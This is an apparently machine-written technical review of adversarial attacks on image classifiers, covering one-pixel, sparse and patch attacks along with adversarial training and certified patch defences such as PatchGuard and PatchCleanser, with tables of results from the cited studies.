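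These lengths can be longer than the actual distances to the decision boundary. For ResNet-50 with AlexNet as the second network, the unrestricted attack's changes averaged 6.79 in length, almost twice the 3.54 average for changes restricted to the central square. The shortest unrestricted change can never be longer than the shortest restricted one, so the unrestricted attack was far from optimal. It uses the same step size for every value, including values that barely affect the score, which makes the change longer than necessary when the whole image can change. This affects comparisons between regions of equal size less.

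The centre may be more sensitive because it usually contains the subject of the photograph, rather than because of its position. If so, moving the subject to the edge of the picture should move the sensitive region with it. Ozbulak and colleagues used the same regions for every photograph, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

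## Attack experiments with single pixels and sparse changes

Changing a single pixel flips the predicted label of many CIFAR-10 images. If all gradient entries of an image were equally large, this would hardly ever happen, because the pixel would reach its minimum or maximum value before the image crossed the decision boundary. Some pixels must therefore matter much more than average, or the images must be unusually close to the boundary, or the boundary must curve towards them.

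### One pixel of any colour

In the best-known experiment, the attacker could change one pixel to any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested three CNNs on CIFAR-10: VGG16, Network in Network, and the All Convolutional Network, which uses strides instead of pooling. Their search used the class probabilities but not the weights or gradients. They attacked each network on 500 images from the version of the test set on the competition website Kaggle, and later on 500 from the original test set. The table gives the percentage of images for which the search found a pixel that changed the label.

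| Network | Kaggle version | Original test set |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| Network in Network | 72.9 | 35.2 |
| VGG16 | 63.5 | 31.4 |

The study became famous for its average on the Kaggle version, 68.36%. On ImageNet, the search succeeded against AlexNet for 16.04% of 150 photographs.

On the Kaggle images, the attack altered only one pixel but moved each of its colour values by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255, about half the range. Allowing the attack to change three pixels instead of one raised its success rate on the All Convolutional Network from 68.7% to 86.5%. The networks were more likely to confuse similar classes, often labelling altered cat images as dogs but hardly ever as cars.

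Goodfellow's explanation, in which many tiny changes add up, concerns changes too faint to see. Su and colleagues suggest that this explanation might be unnecessary because changing one pixel is enough, but changing a pixel by half its range is a large change. A network can be vulnerable both to many faint changes and to a large change in one pixel.

Changing random pixels to random colours succeeded on 49.7% of images for the All Convolutional Network, 41.7% for Network in Network and 15.6% for VGG16. If these rates came from 100 random tries per image, vulnerable pixels were common for the first two networks. But the paper describes the random search both as 100 tries per image and as using the same 80,000 evaluations as the directed search, so it's hard to say how common they were.

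### Dataset version and image size

The Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 has 300,000 images, including some that are rotated, clipped or blurred, or that contain stray bad pixels. Su and colleagues attacked every image they sampled from it, including those the networks already misclassified. From the original test set they used only correctly classified images, on which the networks were also more confident. Images with uncertain predictions tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, so a sample with more of them gives a higher attack success rate even if the network is no more sensitive to single pixels.

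The original test set therefore gives the better estimate of how often one pixel causes an error, about 30% on average. The change of images may not explain the whole difference between the two versions, because the researchers also slightly modified two of the networks. VGG16 was the hardest of the three networks to fool on the Kaggle images, but the All Convolutional Network was the hardest on the originals.

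The ImageNet test could not separate two effects of image size. The photographs had 227×227 pixels, about 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so if the overall length of the gradient stays the same, each pixel's typical influence falls by a factor of about seven. The search also had to cover more pixels. It was limited to about 40,000 evaluations per image, which is 39 per pixel for a CIFAR-10 image but less than one per pixel for an ImageNet photograph. The 16.04% is therefore a lower bound, and probably a loose one. AlexNet also differs from the CIFAR-10 networks and was much less accurate, at 57%.

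### How a one-pixel change spreads

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, followed the altered pixel through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They computed each layer's feature maps for the original image and for the altered one, subtracted them, and kept the largest difference across channels at each position. They call the result a propagation map. (The printed formula omits the absolute value, which would make it miss rises in activation, but the abstract refers to absolute differences.)

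In a successful attack, the difference between the original and attacked images' feature maps began as a small spot and grew. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the feature map, and in places it was almost as large as the strongest activation in the original map.

Some spreading of a single-pixel change is unavoidable, for the same reason that receptive fields grow with depth. After 16 layers of 3×3 filters, a pixel near the centre can affect all of a 32×32 map, and strides reduce the number of layers needed. The weights determine how strong the change is within the range that the architecture allows.

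Vargas and Su compared successful and failed changes to see whether this spread explains the change of label. Of 1,000 trials, 318 changed the label. One failed change faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer. Another spread at least as strongly as a successful one and lowered the network's confidence in "horse" from 99% to 52%. A third also spread strongly, but confidence in "airplane" fell only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over all trials, the maps for successes and failures looked much alike, except that failed changes tended to start farther from the centre of the image and spread more evenly.

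A strong, widespread disturbance is therefore not sufficient to change the label, because its effect depends on its direction in the last layer. Suppose the score gap between two classes is h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are two pooled features. A disturbance that raises both features by 3 does not change the gap. One that lowers h₁ by 1 and raises h₂ by 1 narrows the gap by 2, although it is only a third as large. Propagation maps record the size of a disturbance at each position but not its effect on the score gap, so they cannot show which of these disturbances narrows it.

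### Neighbouring pixels and receptive fields

In a second experiment, Vargas and Su tested whether the attack's success depends on which pixel is changed. They ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then applied each successful colour change to a randomly chosen neighbour of the original pixel and, separately, to a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
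| Original attack, success rate (%) | 59 | 33 |
| Same change, neighbouring pixel (%) | 33.1 | 31.3 |
| Same change, random pixel (%) | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Attacking a neighbouring pixel succeeded about seven times as often as attacking a random one in LeNet and ten times as often in the ResNet. The paper concludes that the networks' weak points are certain receptive fields, not individual pixels or neurons. Its reasoning is that neighbouring pixels lie in the same receptive field and so have the same effect on the convolution.

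The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that vulnerability clusters in small areas. About two thirds of the changes stopped working when they were moved by a single pixel, so the pixels in an area are far from interchangeable. Convolution doesn't make them interchangeable either. With the filter (−1, 2, −1) from the first section, brightening the central pixel raises the response, while brightening its neighbour lowers it. In a deep network for 32×32 images, the receptive fields of the last layers cover the whole image, so they contain a random pixel as well as a neighbouring one. If receptive fields explain the clustering, they must be the small ones of early layers or the effective receptive fields.

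The clustering could also come from the photographs. Adjacent pixels usually belong to the same part of an object and have similar colours, so any classifier might respond to them similarly. Vargas and Su take the similar rates for LeNet and the ResNet as support for their view, but two networks of such different depth could just as well agree because they classify the same images. Repeating the test on a fully connected network, which has no local receptive fields, would help distinguish the two explanations.

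### The state of one-pixel research

Nine years of further work have produced faster searches but few controlled comparisons. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, October 2026) covers 32 studies. Most used CNNs and small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four used highly diverse data. The reviewers judged 28 of the studies reproducible, but complete code was available for only two.

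They warn against ranking attacks by published success rates, because the studies used different datasets, networks and search limits. They also found almost no standardized tests of vision transformers, and say this gap is not evidence for or against the robustness of newer designs. They attribute the drop in success rate from 68% on CIFAR-10 to 16% on ImageNet to ImageNet's larger and richer images, but this explanation needs the same caution.

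In one study of breast tissue images, changing a single pixel lowered a network's confidence that an image showed a dividing cell from 0.96 to 0.10, and such attacks succeeded 91% of the time. Making normal tissue look like a dividing cell was harder, so a single success rate for a network can obscure large differences between classes.

### Benchmarks with a few pixels

Current benchmarks let an attack change several pixels and use much stronger searches. The November 2026 paper *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared a new attack with sparse-AutoAttack, the standard combination of three attacks. The next table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that networks still classified correctly under each attack. Each altered pixel could take any colour.

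| Training | Pixels changed | Still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.1 |
| Against L-infinity changes (five networks) | 20 | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| Against L2 changes (four networks) | 20 | 3.9 to 11.1 |
| Against sparse changes (two networks) | 20 | 31.9 and 56.3 |

Changing five pixels, 0.5% of the image, is enough to make an ordinary ResNet misclassify nearly every image. Adversarial training against faint, widespread changes gives some protection. Networks trained this way still classified a few percent of images correctly with 20 pixels changed, while the ordinary network classified almost none correctly with 10. Only training against sparse changes made a large difference.

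On ImageNet, with images of 224×224 pixels, the corresponding figures are as follows. XCiT is the transformer with convolutional layers from the shift tests.

| Network and training | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 15.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, against L-infinity changes | 9.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50, against L-infinity changes (two versions) | 16.9 and 14.8 | 6.1 and 6.1 | 2.3 and 2.9 |
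| XCiT-S12, against L-infinity changes | 42.9 | 23.4 | 11.7 |

(These percentages count images that a network misclassified from the start as failures, so part of the difference between networks is ordinary accuracy.)

Large images are therefore also vulnerable to sparse changes. After 50 pixels were changed, about one in a thousand, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 2% of the images correctly. The number of pixels needed rose with image size, but much more slowly than the number of pixels available. If each gradient entry shrinks as 1/√d, an image with 49 times as many pixels should require about seven times as many changes, or 35 on ImageNet where five were enough on CIFAR-10. The results fit this estimate, since the CIFAR-10 result for five pixels falls between the ImageNet results for 20 and 50. But the comparison covers only two datasets and uses different networks, so the agreement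 may be a coincidence.

Gradients are poor predictors of the effects of large single-pixel changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the predicted and true effects of altering one more pixel partway through an attack. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on the ImageNet networks. The first-order distance formula can therefore show that a pixel is sensitive to tiny changes, but it is a poor guide to which pixel is most vulnerable over the full range of colours.

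### Training against sparse changes

Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), trained networks on images with a few altered pixels. On MNIST, these networks and those trained against L2 changes were the most robust to sparse attacks. However, according to *Sparse-PGD* (2024), networks trained by this method have poor robustness against stronger sparse attacks.

Two later methods, sAT and sTRADES, do better. Both train on sparsely altered images, and sTRADES also penalizes differences between the network's predictions for an image and for its altered copy. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks alter up to 20 pixels per image, and "steps" is the number of attack steps for each training image.

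| Training | Unaltered images (%) | Attacked images (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 84.5 | 36.2 | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 89.8 | 61.7 | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with smoother labels and added noise, 20 steps | 82.2 | 65.5 | 5 h 22 min |
| The same combination, 1 step | 82.5 | 63.0 | 50 min |

Ordinary networks of this kind reach about 95% accuracy on unaltered images, so the protection lowers accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. It also adds training time. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT took 325 hours on one graphics processor, and the one-step combination took 44 hours.

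One-step training is risky without the smoothing. With plain sAT, it produced a network that correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images, 90.4% of images under the one-step attack, and 0.0% under sparse-AutoAttack. This is catastrophic overfitting, which the section on aliasing mentioned for other norms. Under those norms, it usually happens because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues found that rescaling the one-step changes did not expose the weakness. The strong attack altered quite different pixels, where the network had not learned to withstand changes.

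The choice of which pixels to alter also makes the training loss rough, because a slight change in the weights can move the worst set of pixels to another part of the image. With up to 120 altered pixels, the limit used for sAT and sTRADES, two alterations of the same image can be 26.8 apart in L2 distance. The largest possible gap is about 3.5 under the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 1 under the usual L2 limit of 0.5. The altered image that the network trains on can therefore change much more from one step to the next when the limit is on the number of pixels. Consistent with this argument, the measured loss was rougher than for the other norms even with only one altered pixel.

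Like boundary distances found by search, all such robustness figures are upper limits. Gradient-based attacks left the sAT network correct on about 75% of test images, while a random search left it correct on 35%. The combined attacks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduced this to 31.9%, and reduced the sTRADES network's accuracy to 56.3%. The benefit of sparse training is still large, but testing only with gradients would have overestimated it by a factor of two for sAT.

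### Does the change need to be concentrated?

Successful sparse attacks show that large changes to a few values are enough to change a network's classification, but not that such changes are necessary or even that they exploit the network's main weakness. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) tested this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by limiting the total change to an image, then also capping the change to each value.

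The total change allowed, measured as an L1 length, was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. With a total of 4, an attacker can move four colour values from one end of their range to the other. If each value can change by at most 16/255, the attacker has to spread the same total over at least 64 values. Shirian and co-authors tested 18 settings by running three attacks on six pairs of network and dataset, all with ordinary training. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap on the change per value that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success.

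In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less met this standard. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The 97% partly reflects the researchers' choice of caps that kept at least 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative. The table gives the ImageNet results as percentages of the images that each network originally classified correctly. ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer.

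| Network and attack | Success without cap | Selected cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, APGD-L1 | 89.0 | 4/255 | 85.0 |
| ResNet-50, SLIDE | 86.3 | 8/255 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50, FMN-L1 | 89.7 | 8/255 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 | 63.5 | 4/255 | 67.3 |
| ViT-B/16, SLIDE | 71.1 | 8/255 | 68.3 |
| ViT-B/16, FMN-L1 | 76.0 | 16/255 | 74.0 |

In one row, APGD-L1 did better on ViT-B/16 with the cap than without it, reaching 78.8% at a cap of 32/255. A perfect attack could not do this, because every change that respects the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful changes. The percentages retained are therefore relative to what each attack found. For SLIDE, adding the cap also changed another part of the method, so its results do not isolate the cap's effect.

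Other checks support the main finding. Giving the attacks more steps or restarts on CIFAR-10 left the retained share at about 96%. When Shirian and colleagues matched the total change image by image on ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without a cap and 0.016 with one, so the capped changes were not merely weaker versions of the uncapped ones.

Cutting the largest changes down to a cap after the perturbation was finished made the attacks much less successful than taking the cap into account throughout. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 16/255, the success rates were 46.7% and 92.2% respectively for APGD-L1, and 3.8% and 91.9% for FMN-L1. FMN-L1 looks for the smallest successful change, so its results end close to the decision boundary, and cutting anything off usually moves them back across it. The large changes therefore contributed to the success of those perturbations, but many smaller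 ones could replace them.

### Concentrated and spread-out sensitivity

When the boundary is flat, the gradient determines how far a total change of 4 can shift the score. Without a cap on each value's change, the best attack moves the four most influential values by their full range, which shifts the score by 4 times the average size of the four largest gradient entries. With a cap of 16/255, the best attack spreads the change over about 64 values, and the shift is about 4 times the average size of the 64 largest entries. If only a handful of values had much influence, the second average would be much smaller and the capped attack would usually fail. It still succeeds, which suggests that many values have a useful amount of influence.

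Spread-out changes may still be less efficient than concentrated ones. A total change large enough to flip the label on 90% of images is more than most of them need, so the capped attack could use part of it ineffectively and still succeed. Measuring the smallest sufficient total with and without the cap would show how much efficiency the attacker loses.

Even the more spread-out changes were concentrated in a small share of the image's values. Shirian and colleagues estimated the effective number of altered values, a measure that equals N when N values change by the same amount. In the matched comparison it rose from 215 to 1,770 on ResNet-50, or 1.2% of the values in the image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it rose from 37 to 90, or 2.9%. The cap limits the size of each change but not its location, so all 90 could fit into a 6×6 patch. The study is therefore evidence that attacks do not need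 extreme changes to single pixels, but it does not show whether the altered values have to be close together.

### Why adversarially trained networks differ

Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. APGD-L1 worked with a cap of 32/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 changes, but needed a looser cap of 64/255 on a network trained against several norms. On two XCiT transformers trained against L-infinity changes, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, while SLIDE worked with caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

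The type of training is a plausible cause, but Shirian and colleagues did not test this. L-infinity training teaches a network to withstand small changes to every value at once. A cap forces the attacker towards such changes and rules out the large, isolated ones that the training did not cover.

Training that includes sparser changes should then have the opposite effect, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) trained CNNs and transformers against attacks with a range of norms from L1 to L2, and adjusted each attack until it cut a network's accuracy to a third. After adversarial training, attacks with norms close to L1 had to alter more of the image, often almost all of it.

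Training can't explain why APGD-L1 and SLIDE disagree on the same network. Low success rates probably contribute. The attacks succeeded on only 8% to 13% of images on the two CIFAR-10 networks trained against L1 or several norms. The total change allowed was too small for most images, so the attacker had little to spare, and a slightly less efficient search could push a result below the 95% standard.

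## Attack experiments with patches, and networks with small receptive fields

A patch attack replaces only one small region of an image with arbitrary pixel values. In experiments from 2017 and 2018, patches covering between 2% and 10% of a photograph usually changed the predicted label, and the same patch could work in many positions. Later research attributes much of this to how far a patch's influence reaches inside a network and how the network combines evidence from different positions.

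### The first patch experiments

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, looked for a single patch that would make a network classify any photograph as a toaster. They tested it on five ImageNet CNNs, placing it at random positions on 400 photographs for each patch size. When the attackers had full access to the networks, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of tests, according to a summary in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018). A disguised version had to cover about 35%. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective, so the patch did more than add a second object to the scene.

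Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3, one of the five networks Brown and colleagues had attacked, with a smaller patch that they kept off the main object. It measured 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image, about 2% of the area. They made patches for 14 target classes and placed each in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The patches changed the original label in 78.9% of cases and produced the target label in 74.1%, though with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%. When they let the patch take values outside the range of a real image, the original label changed in 100% of cases and the target label appeared in 89%.

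Success also depended on the target class. "Baseball" patches worked on most kinds of photograph, while "volcano" patches rarely did. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small region can imitate a class with a distinctive local pattern more easily than a class that depends on overall structure.

Brown and colleagues argue that patches work because they are more salient to the network than any real object. They point out that a classifier must give one label even if a photograph contains several objects, so it learns to pick the most salient one. Karmon and colleagues questioned this account by computing which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label. Much of the necessary change lay outside the patch, and in some images almost none lay inside it. This is weak evidence against the salience account, because the method follows gradients in small steps, and gradients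 predict the effects of large changes poorly.

### The same pattern in many places

Karmon and colleagues also moved each of their 14 patches across every second pixel of 100 photographs. On average, a patch removed the original label at 97% of positions and produced the target label with at least 90% confidence at 83%. These patches used values outside the valid pixel range, so the percentages overstate how well patches in a real picture would work. Brown and colleagues placed larger patches with valid pixel values at random positions, and their results support the same conclusion.

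A patch works in many positions only if its makers optimize it for many positions. When Karmon and colleagues optimized a patch for one position in one photograph, moving it by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed on other photographs unless the team copied the border of pixels around it as well.

This failure can occur even in a shift-invariant network, because shift invariance concerns shifts of the whole picture, and moving only the patch creates a different picture. But if each cell of the last feature map depends on only a small area, and the network averages the scores of all cells, a patch contributes nearly the same amount wherever it is. Its contribution varies only with the pixels right next to it and its alignment to the stride. Copying the border made the patch work again, which suggests that ordinary CNNs behave partly like this.

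Faint changes are less effective when confined to a smaller region, as the first-order distance formula predicts. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, restricted faint PGD noise to the centre of the image and changed each value by at most 0.02. The attack succeeded on all images when it could alter the whole image or three quarters of it, on 84% with half, and on 36% with a quarter. The test used only 50 images and one network. A patch covering 2% of the image can still succeed because its pixels may change by any amount.

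### How a patch reaches the final answer

Xiang and colleagues examined what happens inside a ResNet-50 when a patch covers 3% of the image. The network averages its last feature map and then applies a linear layer. Applying the linear layer to each cell of the map and averaging afterwards gives the same result. Each cell therefore has its own class scores and local prediction, and the network's answer comes from the average of those scores. The table gives percentages for ImageNet, ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and CIFAR-10.

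| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, original images | 59.9 | 15.3 | 27.0 |
| Wrong local predictions, attacked images | 84.4 | 56.4 | 67.0 |
| Wrong final labels, attacked images | 99.9 | 99.1 | 95.5 |

A patch covering 3% of the pixels thus corrupted 24 to 41% of the local predictions, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the network's large receptive field. In one dimension, a receptive field of width r overlaps a patch of width p if it starts at any of p + r − 1 positions. Receptive fields start every s pixels, where s is the combined stride of the network, so the patch touches at most

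⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224×224 image. In a network with receptive field r = 17 and stride s = 8, it affects at most 48/8 = 6 cells along each axis, or 36 in total. The whole map has 26×26 = 676 cells, so the patch cannot affect at least 640 of them. In ResNet-50, r is 483 and s is 32. The same formula gives 17 cells along each axis, but the map is only seven cells wide, so the patch can influence all 49 cells from any position.

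The formula counts every cell that a patch could affect, however weakly, but the effective receptive field is smaller. On ImageNette, about 44% of the local predictions were still correct under attack, but nearly all the final labels were wrong, because an average depends on the size of the scores as well as on how many cells agree.

Suppose 48 of the 49 cells each favour the correct class by 2, for a total of 96. The last cell can reverse the result if its score gap falls below −96, and averaging does not limit how low the gap can go. Xiang and colleagues found that patches produced unusually large local scores for the wrong class. If the network clips each gap to between −10 and 10, the last cell can lower the total only to 86. An attacker would then need to control at least nine cells to reverse the result.

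Clipping gives little protection if the patch can affect every cell, since the attack only has to push every gap slightly below zero. A small receptive field alone isn't enough either. In the network with 676 cells, suppose the gap is 2 in favour of the correct class at each of the 640 cells the patch can't affect, for a total of 1,280. The other 36 can still outweigh them if each gap falls below about −35.6. Clipping at −10 limits those 36 to a total of −360, so the two measures together protect this image against any patch of that size.

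Global averaging makes a CNN's output shift-invariant, but it also lets a few extreme values dominate. This weakness comes from adding up unlimited scores, not from the invariance itself. Clipping each cell's score before averaging limits the damage and preserves the invariance, because clipping treats all positions alike.

### BagNets and robust masking

If large receptive fields are part of the problem, shrinking them should help. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) had already built such networks to make decisions easier to explain. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 ones, so each cell's receptive field is a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network then averages the cells' scores.

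BagNets ignore how the parts of an object fit together, yet they classify photographs fairly well. With 33-pixel squares, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet. The loss of accuracy is clearer when only the top label counts, with Xiang and colleagues reporting 56.5% for the 17-pixel BagNet and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

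A small receptive field limits how many cells a patch can influence, so local processing is not in itself what makes CNNs vulnerable to patch attacks. A BagNet, the most local network discussed here, is the easiest to protect. It still needs a safe way of combining its cells, because plain averaging gives no guarantee against patch attacks.

PatchGuard, the defence that Xiang and colleagues built on BagNets, uses robust masking. For each class, it sets negative local scores to zero, finds the window of cells with the most evidence for that class, discards that window, and adds up the remaining scores. The window is as large as the biggest group of cells a patch could corrupt.

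After the method discards a window, the wrong class has no more evidence than it had outside the patch's reach. If the false evidence is strong enough to make the corrupted window stand out, the method discards that window. If it is weaker, the method discards another window that holds at least as much evidence for that class.

For example, suppose a patch can corrupt two neighbouring cells in a row of ten. The correct class scores 3 in every cell and its rival scores 1. The attacker can erase the correct class's evidence in two cells, and the method may discard two more, which leaves 6 × 3 = 18. The rival keeps at most 8 × 1 = 8, so no patch can change the label. With plain addition, if the attacker raised the rival's score to 100 in both corrupted cells, the rival would win by 208 to 24.

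Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which this check, run for every window and every rival class, proves that no patch of a given size can change the label. On ImageNet, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was 32.3% for patches covering 1% of the image and 19.7% for 3%, the best results at the time. Certified accuracy depends on training as well as architecture. For 2% patches, it was 26.0% with a training step that hides the region with the most evidence for the correct class, and 13.3% without that step.

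Varying the receptive field tests the explanation more directly. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10, whose images Xiang and colleagues enlarged to 192×192 pixels for the BagNets. Patch sizes refer to the original 32×32 images, and "clean accuracy" means accuracy on unaltered images with the defence on.

| Receptive field | Clean accuracy, 2×2 patch | Certified accuracy, 2×2 patch | Clean accuracy, 8×8 patch | Certified accuracy, 8×8 patch |
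|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33×33 | 89.8 | 61.0 | 87.9 | 20.6 |
| 17×17 | 84.5 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 26.8 |
| 9×9 | 75.7 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 37.5 |

Against the larger patch, certified accuracy nearly doubled as the receptive field shrank, even though clean accuracy fell by 13 points. Against the smaller patch, the gain from shrinking the receptive field and the loss in clean accuracy roughly cancelled. On ImageNette, with patches covering 3% of the image, the network with a 17-pixel receptive field had the highest certified accuracy, at 83.0%, compared with 82.1% for the 33-pixel network and 79.8% for the 9-pixel one.

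These results support the explanation, but part of the trend comes from the calculation itself. A wider receptive field requires a larger window, which makes the proof harder to complete whether or not a real patch would succeed. Attacking BagNets with different receptive field sizes, all using the same plain averaging, would measure the effect of the receptive field itself.

### Newer certified defences

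*PatchCleanser* (2021) moved the masking from the feature map to the input image, so it works with any classifier, including those with large receptive fields. It uses a set of masks, at least one of which completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. The classifier labels the image under each mask. If the labels disagree, the method applies a second round of masks to choose among them, because a wrong label that depends on the patch changes once a second mask covers the patch. The robustness guarantee holds for every image that the classifier labels correctly under all pairs of masks.

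*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a faster version with a single round of masks and compared it with earlier defences. These included Clipped BagNet, which limits the scores of each cell, and de-randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among predictions from narrow strips of the image. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Base network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
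|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 |
| De-randomized smoothing | ResNet on strips | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard | BagNet | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser | ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| PatchCleanser | Vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| CertMask | ResNet | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| CertMask | Vision transformer | 84.5 | 75.5 |

The ResNet results for PatchCleanser show that networks with large receptive fields can still be certified. The masks remove the patch before it reaches the network, so it doesn't matter how far its influence would have spread.

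CertMask's certified accuracies are doubtful, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure. CertMask's masks cover every possible patch position six times, and its voting rule returns a class that receives exactly six votes, or the majority class if there is none. Suppose six of 30 masks hide the patch, and the patch turns 23 of the other 24 predictions into "toaster" and leaves one correct. The correct label then has seven votes, so no class has exactly six and "toaster" wins with 23. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that the vote then gives the right answer.

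Work on certification has continued along both lines. *MRCert* (October 2026) treats PatchCURE as the state of the art in masking. It uses PatchCURE's vision transformer, which has small receptive fields, so the idea behind BagNets is still in use in newer networks. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the k highest-scoring classes. Even with a patch size of 96 pixels, its method certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples.

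Certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under an actual attack, as a test on German traffic signs illustrates. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), published in November, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images for a wide CNN and 4.8% for a ResNet-50, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. When the researchers applied real adversarial patches, the defended networks still labelled 72.8% and 74.6% of images correctly. (They had optimized these patches against the undefended networks, so a patch aimed at the defence could do more damage.)

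Certified accuracy was low largely because the masks caused errors in networks that had not been trained on partly covered signs. Training on masked images raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.6 and 2.4 points. The test used 2,000 images, and each network was trained once.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

A network with large receptive fields may still base its decisions mainly on local details. Brendel and Bethge found signs of this in VGG-16. They covered several squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the combined effect on a class score equals the sum of the individual effects if the squares are far enough apart. VGG-16 behaved similarly for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between squares. When effects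 add up this way, a patch can add evidence for a class regardless of what the rest of the image contains.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin, and had people and networks classify the images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

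The architecture did not fix this preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for recognizing the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The 9-pixel BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs when trained on photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted images when trained on those. For ResNet-50, the figures were 92.9% and 79.0%.

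*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the interpretation. The supposed texture images also contained colours and fragments of outlines, and the texture filled both the object and the background, which favoured texture in any network that averages over positions. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

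Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape as well. To reduce texture, they applied a smoothing filter that preserves edges. They used 800 photographs and 20 human participants. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

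| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed from the images, but almost three quarters when small pieces of the images were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6×6 shuffle, with no change to the architecture. EfficientNet still depended on local shape as much as the basic ResNet-50 did, so training may not be the only factor.

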